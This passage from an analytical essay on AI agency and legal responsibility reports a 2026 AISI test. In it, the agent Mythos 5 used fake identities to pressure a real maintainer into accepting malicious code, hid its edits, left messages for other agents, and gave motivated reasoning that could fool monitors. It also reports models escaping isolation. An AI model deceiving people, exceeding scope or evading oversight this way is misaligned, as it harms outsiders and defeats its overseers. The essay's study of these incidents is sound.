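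In the worst run, Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, then created several false identities and used them to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

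People at AISI and the companies chose a good deal of this:

- AISI set the goal of retrieving the flag.
- It left internet access on, so that agents could download tools and so that the test would resemble a real attack.
- It switched off the companies' filters against misuse of the models for hacking, to measure what the models were fully capable of.
- It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened.
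- It didn't tell the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary.
- In a number of runs it had misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its scope.
- Anthropic and OpenAI decided how to train the models.

But nobody instructed the agents to do any of the following:

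- treat a software project unconnected with the test as a way to the flag
- invent people and use them to put pressure on a real person
- disguise what they had done when somebody objected
- leave public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, some of which later agents found and used.

AISI reports that agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended. The misconfigured prompt therefore does not seem to explain every case, though it may explain some, since an agent that sees no permitted route may well try a forbidden one.

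### How critics read the first list

AISI's incident was one of several. The same summer, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had got around controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected some of their own tests to the internet.

Public discussion of these events exasperated critics. *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (The Irish Times, 2026) argues that agents act within parameters that people set and must set correctly, but that the AI industry tends to blame its models instead. In TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent "rogue" is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), Bernard Montel, an executive at Tenable, likewise argues that the word "rogue" gives vendors a scapegoat and draws attention away from strict permissions and isolated networks. Tenable sells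 security products, so it would benefit if customers agreed. *The Other AIs*, in The Contrarian, adds that talk about what AI might decide displaces talk about what its makers are choosing now.

The critics have a strong case about AISI's test, because describing only the agent's lies would leave out the human failures. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but shared one failure, that nobody was monitoring the tests. AISI largely agrees. It concedes that it once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

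The claim about parameters is less convincing because "within parameters" can mean two things. The agents stayed within parameters by definition if that means doing only what their internet connection made possible, but not if it means keeping to the scope of the test, since AISI counted 19 actions beyond it. Johnson and Verdicchio's 2017 argument about limits has the same problem. AISI could have set narrower limits, and says it is now doing so, but that doesn't explain why the agent picked this project and this maintainer.

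Montel goes further and denies that models have any agency, calling them optimisation engines. He says that when an agent behaves unpredictably, it is almost always doing what it was optimised to do by a route its developers "failed to anticipate". This is very close to what Chan and colleagues mean by agency. If Montel wants regulators to require strict limits on what agents can reach, his best argument is that agents tend to find routes their developers did not anticipate.

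In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argues that early coverage of the OpenAI incident repeated the industry's own story about powerful agents. Higgins thinks OpenAI had simply failed to restrict agents that were following a logical path to an outside server. These claims could both be true, since a company can exaggerate a product's power for profit and also lose control of it, but the failure to restrict the agents is still alarming.

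Critics rarely discuss the fact that tracing an AI's actions back to humans doesn't always lead to the company that built it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains near the beginning that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models were off. Both statements are true, and both describe choices made by somebody other than Anthropic. But AISI's choices don't explain the part of the incident that depends on how Anthropic trained the model. To its credit, Anthropic also investigated what the incident revealed about the model's alignment, and The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes its admission that the failures "speak to wider issues with the model's conduct in evaluation settings". A less candid developer could easily report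 the tester's choices and leave out what the incident revealed about its own model.

### What happened when only the model changed

Defenders of the rebuttal would start from the other list and ask why the agent did something nobody had asked it to do. In October, AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation based on replaying the incident.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's version. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness periodically replaces the older record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet's responses, or asked it about the maintainer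 and the scope of the task.

With about four such edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it carry on, it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with 16 edits. It usually stopped only when they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

These results are the nearest thing we have to a measurement of goal-directedness, because the model kept working towards the same outcome when the researchers changed the circumstances. They also partly support the critics, because a plain prohibition stopped 22 of 25 runs, and AISI hadn't included one in July. Adding that sentence to the prompt might have prevented the worst of the incident, although a rule that fails 12% of the time is not a reliable safeguard.

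The replays support describing Mythos 5 as goal-directed, but they make it harder to say what, if anything, it believed. On Dennett's approach, attributing a belief or goal to the model should help us predict what it does. The model often stated during the original run that its target was simulated. If that belief explained the attack, the attack should have stopped once the model had good evidence that the target was real, but it didn't. Saying that the model was trying to finish the task predicts its behavior much better.

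Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's stated reasons were biased towards whatever would let it continue. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although many human programmers use such tools. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models gave, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness would have produced mistakes in both directions.

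Anthropic's replays allow a more direct comparison. From one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13% of runs under similar conditions, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios in which an agent working on a security challenge could attack an outsider, and counted how often each model tried to deliver harmful code:

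| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Every model had the same goals, tools and supervision, so these choices can't explain the difference between 60% and zero. Someone who investigated only how AISI set up its test would miss this difference. It is the best evidence in either incident for the rebuttal's view that we have to examine the system as well as the people around it.

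Critics can answer that the models differ because the people who developed them trained them differently. That is a good answer about responsibility. If Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of runs and its successor in 0.3%, Anthropic presumably had some power to change the rate. But nobody at Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 should deceive software maintainers, just as nobody at the airline decided to require boarding passes. Järviniemi and colleagues think training may have favoured finishing tasks too strongly, but they call their evidence indirect because they don't know how the companies trained the models.

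The table's results are also hard to interpret. The newer Anthropic models were more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore can't tell how much the newer models have improved and how much they are better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so its 32% may not reflect what it would do to a real project. The models also stopped for different reasons. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into practical obstacles, so its zero is weaker evidence that it would choose not to attack.

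The finding about motivated reasoning matters for Martin's advice too. Monitoring would very probably have helped in July, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic said its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But according to Järviniemi and colleagues, in a similar incident at Anthropic, a monitor that reviewed transcripts afterwards would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning made the action look justified. To supervise an agent well, people need to know how its explanations tend to go wrong.

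### What is left of the argument about the chess robot?

In 2017 Johnson and Verdicchio dismissed Omohundro's chess robot, which would break into computers to help it play, arguing that people would first have to give it the means. Their argument still partly holds, since a program that can only output chess moves can't attack anything. In AISI's test, people did supply the means by leaving the internet connection on.

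The OpenAI incident is harder for them. The developers had tried to withhold access, and the models gained it by exploiting weaknesses in the controls. A retired software developer describes the shock of this in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026). During the developer's career, a program that needed access to another system had to wait until someone provided it. These models didn't have to wait because they were capable enough to get around the restrictions, which didn't require them to be conscious.

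Johnson and Verdicchio could reply that OpenAI gave its models the means to acquire further means by giving them the ability to run commands and find security flaws. They did allow for that possibility, but the reply greatly weakens their reassurance. It is comforting that a chess robot can't do this unless we connect it, but not that a model can't do it unless we give it general abilities and make a mistake in confining it, because companies sell those abilities and several have already made that mistake.

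Recent evidence also counts against their claim that the machines in such stories would need a radically different kind of computing. The models of 2026 were developed from the language models that Chan and colleagues wrote about.

AISI's incident only partly vindicates Omohundro, though. His robot had a harmless goal and turned to crime to achieve it. AISI had asked its agents to break into a network, but nobody expected them to attack people outside it. The incident shows that a model can lose sight of a task's limits during a hacking exercise. We can't conclude that it would do the same if asked to play chess, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence about tasks other than security challenges. AISI (2026) still considers the question urgent outside testing, because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervising them.

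### Should people hand decisions to AI?

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies began to argue in public about how much people should delegate to AI. Axios reported on 25 November, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

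Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* in Newsweek. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

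Nobody in this argument took the tool view. Asking whether AI should make a decision makes sense only if AI could make it, and all of these executives seem to assume that it can or soon will be able to. Critics have reason to be suspicious of that assumption, since the executives all sell AI and benefit when it seems powerful. An executive who talks about "humanity" handing over power also leaves out the companies that would own the systems.

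But the worry doesn't depend on whether the executives are sincere, because people could also lose control gradually, as Chan and colleagues had warned. Amodei's distinction is clear enough at the extremes, but most delegation falls between driving a car and governing a country. Deciding 200,000 benefit claims is a task, just as deciding 10,000 refund claims is, but for the claimants it is also a large part of being governed. Officials could delegate many such tasks, each for a sensible reason, without anyone proposing to let AI govern.

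## Who answers for harm: courts, statutes and workplaces

While executives argue about handing decisions to AI, courts and legislatures already have to settle who is responsible when those decisions go wrong. Companies have seldom argued outright in court that the AI was responsible. The best-known example is a dispute over an airline refund, though the airline's argument differed slightly from the one people remember.

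### The airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to refund the difference.

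Air Canada told the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, that Moffatt could have found the right information on the linked page, and that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the website, the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

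Many people now take Rivers's paraphrase for the airline's own words. *AB 316* (2025), an analysis the California Senate Rules Committee wrote for legislators, repeats a BBC report that the airline said its chatbot was a "separate legal entity". Air Canada's broader argument was that it wasn't liable for what its agents and representatives tell customers. That had little to do with AI, since it would also cover call-centre staff.

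So the ruling isn't much evidence for the tool view, although the phrase "just a part of Air Canada's website" seems to support it. The airline would very probably have owed Moffatt the same amount if an employee had given him that advice by phone. Rivers didn't know what kind of software the chatbot was, because Air Canada provided no information about it. He needed to know only that the airline had offered it to customers without taking enough care, that its answer was misleading, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money.

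Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether they protected it. A company that submits its terms might do better. The next passenger seems more likely to lose because of Nissenbaum's barrier of "ownership without liability" than because of any theory about chatbots.

### When a vendor says that its software doesn't decide

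Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the company benefits if the court believes that its software decides nothing. Critics usually worry about the opposite case, in which a company benefits if people believe that its software makes decisions.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform starting in 2017, and that every employer rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

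American employment discrimination law applies to employers, and the main federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent of" one. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. "Agent" is a legal term here, and it would apply to Workday the company, not to its software, which nobody has suggested suing.

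Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly builds a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers use it without knowing. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the statutes don't cover the vendor either, nobody is liable. Lin thought Congress had included agents in the definition to close gaps like this one. She added that neither the statutes nor earlier cases distinguish between delegating a job to a person and to an automated system.

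However, she didn't rule that every software company is an agent. If an employer sorts its applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't responsible, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's software, by contrast, allegedly recommends some candidates and rejects others, rather than just applying employers' criteria "in a rote way."

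This distinction is close to what Chan and colleagues call underspecification. The more an employer leaves to the software, the stronger the case that it has delegated part of its hiring to the software's supplier. A court may therefore need to know how much a system works out for itself to hold *people* liable. Mobley would be worse off if the judge had accepted that software never decides anything.

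Workday defends itself in terms that critics of AI agency might use. A spokesperson told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. In a filing of 10 November 2026 quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". But Mobley's complaint quotes a promise on Workday's website to reduce hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". The software can have both uses, since customers set it up differently, but a vendor shouldn't be able to advertise automatic rejections to employers and then tell rejected applicants that only the employers reject people.

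No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In the 2024 ruling, Lin considered only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim, and dismissed the part that accused Workday of intentional discrimination. More than 15,000 people have since joined the age claim. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that Workday wants the judge to break up this group, arguing that each customer configures the software differently and that nobody has shown its tools assessed most of the applications. The judge plans to hear arguments on the proposed class action in March 2027.

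Workday's argument that each employer configures its software differently may matter more than any argument about agency. If every version works differently, each applicant may have to prove a separate case against a company with far more money. Applicants can also lose for reasons unrelated to the technology. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) discusses two recent decisions that show an employer can defeat such a claim without any court deciding whether the employer used AI.

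### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code (AB 316) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The Senate committee's analysis reports no known case of a defendant using this defence successfully, and gives Air Canada as an example of a company that tried. So the law mostly bars a defence that was not working anyway. It might still help claimants in settlement talks, where a company could otherwise use the defence to discourage them even though it would fail in court.

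California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. Legislators didn't need to agree about AI agency to pass it, because the ban works the same way whether AI can really cause harm autonomously or only seems to. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 316* (2025), describes AI systems as "tools used by human beings", not responsible actors. A few paragraphs later it predicts that some of their actions will be neither what the owner wanted nor "traceable to a human design choice". These statements are consistent if the first is about responsibility and the second is about behaviour, which is roughly the rebuttal's position.

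The ban is also narrower than it looks. A plaintiff who sues for negligence still has to prove that the defendant was careless, because the ban doesn't make anyone liable. It expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault. The Senate clarified this point in September 2025, after the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that courts might otherwise exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved.

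That was reasonable, because a defendant should be able to show what happened. But defendants can still make much of the forbidden argument by presenting it as one about foreseeability. The airline in the refund case couldn't tell a Californian court that its agent had rejected the claims autonomously, but it could say that no reasonable company would have foreseen a rule about boarding passes. According to an earlier analysis quoted in the Assembly committee's own, the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably, but the final text doesn't clearly do that. A passenger's best answer is still that the airline had to foresee only the general kind of mistake.

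*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### Personhood and the inquiries into AI companies

Some American states, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have refused to let AI be a legal person, which blocks another way of avoiding liability. The worry is what Timaite and Castelle call "agency washing", which would leave victims to sue software with few assets.

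Neither state had to deny that AI acts in order to deny it personhood. Both laws also exclude animals, which plainly pursue goals. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and declare AI systems non-sentient. The rest of the bill doesn't need that claim, because a victim couldn't collect damages from a machine with no money, whether or not it was conscious. Companies are legal persons in every state without being conscious. The case against AI personhood is therefore mostly practical, and it would be weaker if the law required an AI with legal personhood to carry enough insurance to cover the harm it caused.

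Regulators don't need a theory of machine minds to investigate AI companies. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. Axios later reported that the commission was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which lets it examine what a company promised about safety and what it did.

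Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Both had disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and broken into other systems. Since August, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

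The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service, but it doesn't exclude testing "in real world conditions". The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the research exclusion puts these incidents outside the Act. The companies could say that they had planned a closed test, and that an accident isn't a real-world test. The Commission could answer that a test which reaches strangers' computers is taking place in the real world, whatever the testers planned. The companies would also find it hard to claim the exclusion for a model already on sale.

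The companies' argument gets stronger the more the agents did on their own. If an engineer had pointed the model at somebody else's server, nobody would call the test closed. Talk of AI agency could therefore reduce a company's liability even when it is accurate. But the Act requires exempt research to comply with other EU law, so winning this argument wouldn't make a break-in lawful.

### Hiding behind the system, and hiding behind the worker

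The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham called the behaviour critics fear most "agency laundering" in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). People launder their agency when they use a technology or process to act and then let it stop others from demanding an account of the bad results. The paper's examples include how Uber's app deals with drivers and the use of algorithms to evaluate schoolteachers.

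Delegating isn't enough to count as laundering. Suppose the airline writes, "Our software rejected your claim because you sent no boarding pass. If that is wrong, write to Maria Ortiz, who runs the refunds department." This letter attributes the rejection to software but doesn't launder the managers' agency, because it gives the passenger a reason she can dispute and a person who must reply. "After careful review, your claim does not qualify" could launder their agency without mentioning software. A manager can also hide behind a committee or a formula, so laundering doesn't depend on the system being an agent. Laundering differs from Matthias's responsibility gap because somebody *is* responsible and is avoiding the question.

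Blame can also fall on the wrong human. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some workers to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest worker takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that a signal had gone to the valve. Describing what followed as human error leaves out whoever designed the panel.

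Johnson and Verdicchio's advice to "follow the humans" protects against people using an AI system to launder their responsibility, but it can worsen the "crumple zone" problem, in which blame falls on an operator who had little control over the system. The first human an investigator finds will often be the one who clicked "confirm". The advice helps only if the investigator keeps going until she reaches someone who could have changed the system.

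### Sixteen workers

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems at work: six in healthcare, five in finance, and five in management or in jobs scheduled by a system. The interviews show how easily the power to make a decision can be separated from the duty to explain it.

The doctors mostly kept both the power to decide and the duty to answer for decisions. A radiologist described the AI as being in the background while people made the final call. The bank staff kept only the duty, because automated systems approved or refused loans and the staff had to tell the customers. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer had seen two customers in very similar situations get different answers and could offer them little more than an apology. Two branch managers described bankruptcies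 caused by medical events or natural disasters that they thought the system had weighed wrongly. They had few ways to add this information or change the result.

Other workers could disobey the system but had to justify doing so. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". At a chain where software assigned staff to their stations, somebody came in once a week to check that the crew was following the assignments.

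Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry". The bankers had to explain decisions they hadn't made, but the interviews don't show that their employers punished them for the results, so this isn't quite a moral crumple zone. A study of sixteen people can't show how common the problem is. Many of the systems scored loans or drew up rotas, with little of the planning and tool use of a modern AI agent. That makes the study more useful here, because it suggests that an employer can put a worker in this position with quite ordinary software.

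Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, make a similar point about government offices. They use "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears, and argue that it results from how people design the technology and the institution, not from AI as such. They would require clear human lines of accountability and give staff the means to verify that a system is working correctly. They want humans in those lines because accountability depends on penalties, which can't deter software.

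In practice, verification often falls short. In Shimabukuro's (2026) transcript of an *MIT Sloan Management Review* video about AI agents, a remark by the management scholar Thomas Davenport appears under the caption "Human oversight is becoming performative". Bank staff who can't see why the system refused a loan aren't usefully overseeing it.

### Should only people "decide"?

If talk of AI agency lets people avoid responsibility for harm, legislators might start by changing their own wording. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) proposes that statutes reserve "decide" for human or institutional acts with legal or material effects, and use "score", "rank" or "classify" for what systems do. A rule would name the contractor that deploys a face-matching algorithm, the developer that trained it and the thresholds it must meet, instead of using the phrase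 "AI verifies identity".

This is good drafting because a regulator can test whether a face-matching program meets an error threshold, but not whether it "recognises" people. Naming the contractor also makes clear whom to fine. Brookings is right that producing an output is different from deciding to use it, at least when someone looks at the output first.

The airline's AI refund agent paid 6,000 claims without a person choosing to pay any of them. We can still say that the airline decided to pay, just as we say that a company decides what its clerks decide on its behalf. But the statute has to make this explicit. Otherwise a company could argue that a rule about "decisions" doesn't apply, because only people decide and no person did.

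In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar argument from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. EU data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and SCHUFA maintained that it only produced scores, while its customers, such as banks, made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it, partly because a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law's protection. SCHUFA would have had a stronger case if the law had reserved the word "decision" for the institution that acts on a score.

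Legislators also have to regulate behaviour that no person or institution decided on. Brookings writes that AI systems "do not choose the objectives". People did choose the final objective in the AI Security Institute's test in July 2026, but nobody chose the maintainer whom the agent tried to deceive. The institute did not decide to deceive him, so a rule that covered only institutions' decisions would miss the attempted deception.

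Legislators can cover harm caused by AI agents without calling software a decision-maker. For example, a rule might require whoever deploys an agent to record every command it issues, stop it when a command falls outside its written permissions, and report the incident within three days. The rule places every duty on a person or company and doesn't contain the word "agency". But legislators would only think to write it if they already accepted that systems issue commands their owners didn't ask for.

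For this reason, what legislators believe about AI matters more than the verbs they use. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) want people to treat generative AI as a product and hold its developers liable for harm, like the maker of any dangerous product. That would help many victims. But they also wrote that January that the evidence doesn't support the industry's claim that these systems can act as agents "in a meaningful way". A legislator who believed this might see no need for the rule about unexpected commands, and the incidents of the following summer showed why it was needed.

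It is probably best to use "decide" only for people and institutions wherever a statute assigns a duty, to state that a deployer answers for automated results as if it had made the decisions itself, and to describe separately what the system does.

How much anyone has to find out about the software varies a great deal from rule to rule:

| Rule | What a court or regulator must know about the software |
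|---|---|
| A company answers for misleading information it gives customers | What it told them |
| Nobody may plead that an AI caused the harm autonomously | Nothing |
| An AI can't be a legal person | Nothing |
| A vendor counts as an employer's agent | Whether it takes part in choosing candidates or only applies the employer's criteria |
| A company pays if it was negligent | What kinds of mistake a careful company would have foreseen |
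| A deployer must limit and monitor its agents | What they can do, and what they tend to do without instructions |
| A court punishes the AI itself | Whether it can act on reasons of right and wrong |

The first three rules work equally well for people who think AI agency is a myth. The next three depend on facts about goal-directed behaviour, though people can establish those facts without using the word "agency". Only the last rule requires a view on moral agency, and none of the laws or cases here includes that rule.

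### Settling the refund case

The airline wrongly rejected 1,200 claims under a rule that nobody had written. Here is one reasonable way to divide the work of putting this right:

| | Explanation | Payment | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Tells each passenger the real reason and names a manager who must reply | Refunds all 1,200 fares | Reopens all 4,000 rejections |
| Managers | Explain why they skipped the trial run | Nothing personally, in the ordinary case | Test any new version, and let the reviewer stop it |
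| Developer | Discloses its tests and its reasons for promising that the agent needed little supervision | Reimburses the airline in part, if that promise was careless | Corrects the product and warns other customers |
| Labelling contractor | Produces the instructions it gave its labellers | Nothing, if it followed the developer's orders | Changes the instructions if the developer asks |
| Labellers | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
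| Reviewer | Says what she saw and what her managers told her | Nothing | Reports patterns she notices |
| Software | Supplies records | Nothing | Nothing, since people have to correct it |

Passengers shouldn't have to know how the companies share the cost. If the average fare was $300, the airline owes $360,000. It can then try to recover some of the money from the developer. If a court found the developer one-third to blame, the developer would owe the airline $120,000. If their contract ruled this out, the airline would bear the whole loss, which would give it a good reason to run a trial next time.

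The airline should reopen every rejection, because many passengers with good claims will have given up without complaining. It should also treat the agent's own explanations with caution. According to Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, when the social network X briefly suspended its own chatbot, Grok, users who asked Grok why got inconsistent explanations. A record of which files the refund agent opened before each rejection would be better evidence than anything it wrote afterwards. Even with that record, a manager still has to explain why the airline let the agent run.

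The reviewer is the person most likely to become a crumple zone, because her name is on all 4,000 rejections. The airline might respond to the scandal by halving her load to 400 rejections per eight-hour shift, which would give her 72 seconds for each instead of 36. Suppose a glance and a click take 20 seconds, while a proper check, which means opening the booking and finding out what happened to the flight, takes four minutes. If she has to spend the same time on every claim, she can't check any of them properly at either speed.

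She could have done much better by checking a few claims properly and only glancing at the rest. At 400 claims a day, she would have had time to check about 94 properly, and even at 800 she could have checked 58. Since 30% of the agent's rejections were wrong, she would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one mistake by properly checking ten randomly chosen claims, probably on the first morning.

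So the extra seconds matter less than whether she is allowed to choose which claims to check, see the bookings, and stop the run when she finds something wrong. If she had been allowed to do those things and still clicked "confirm" 4,000 times, she would deserve some of the blame. But she controlled little more than the button, and the managers who gave her the job should answer for that too.
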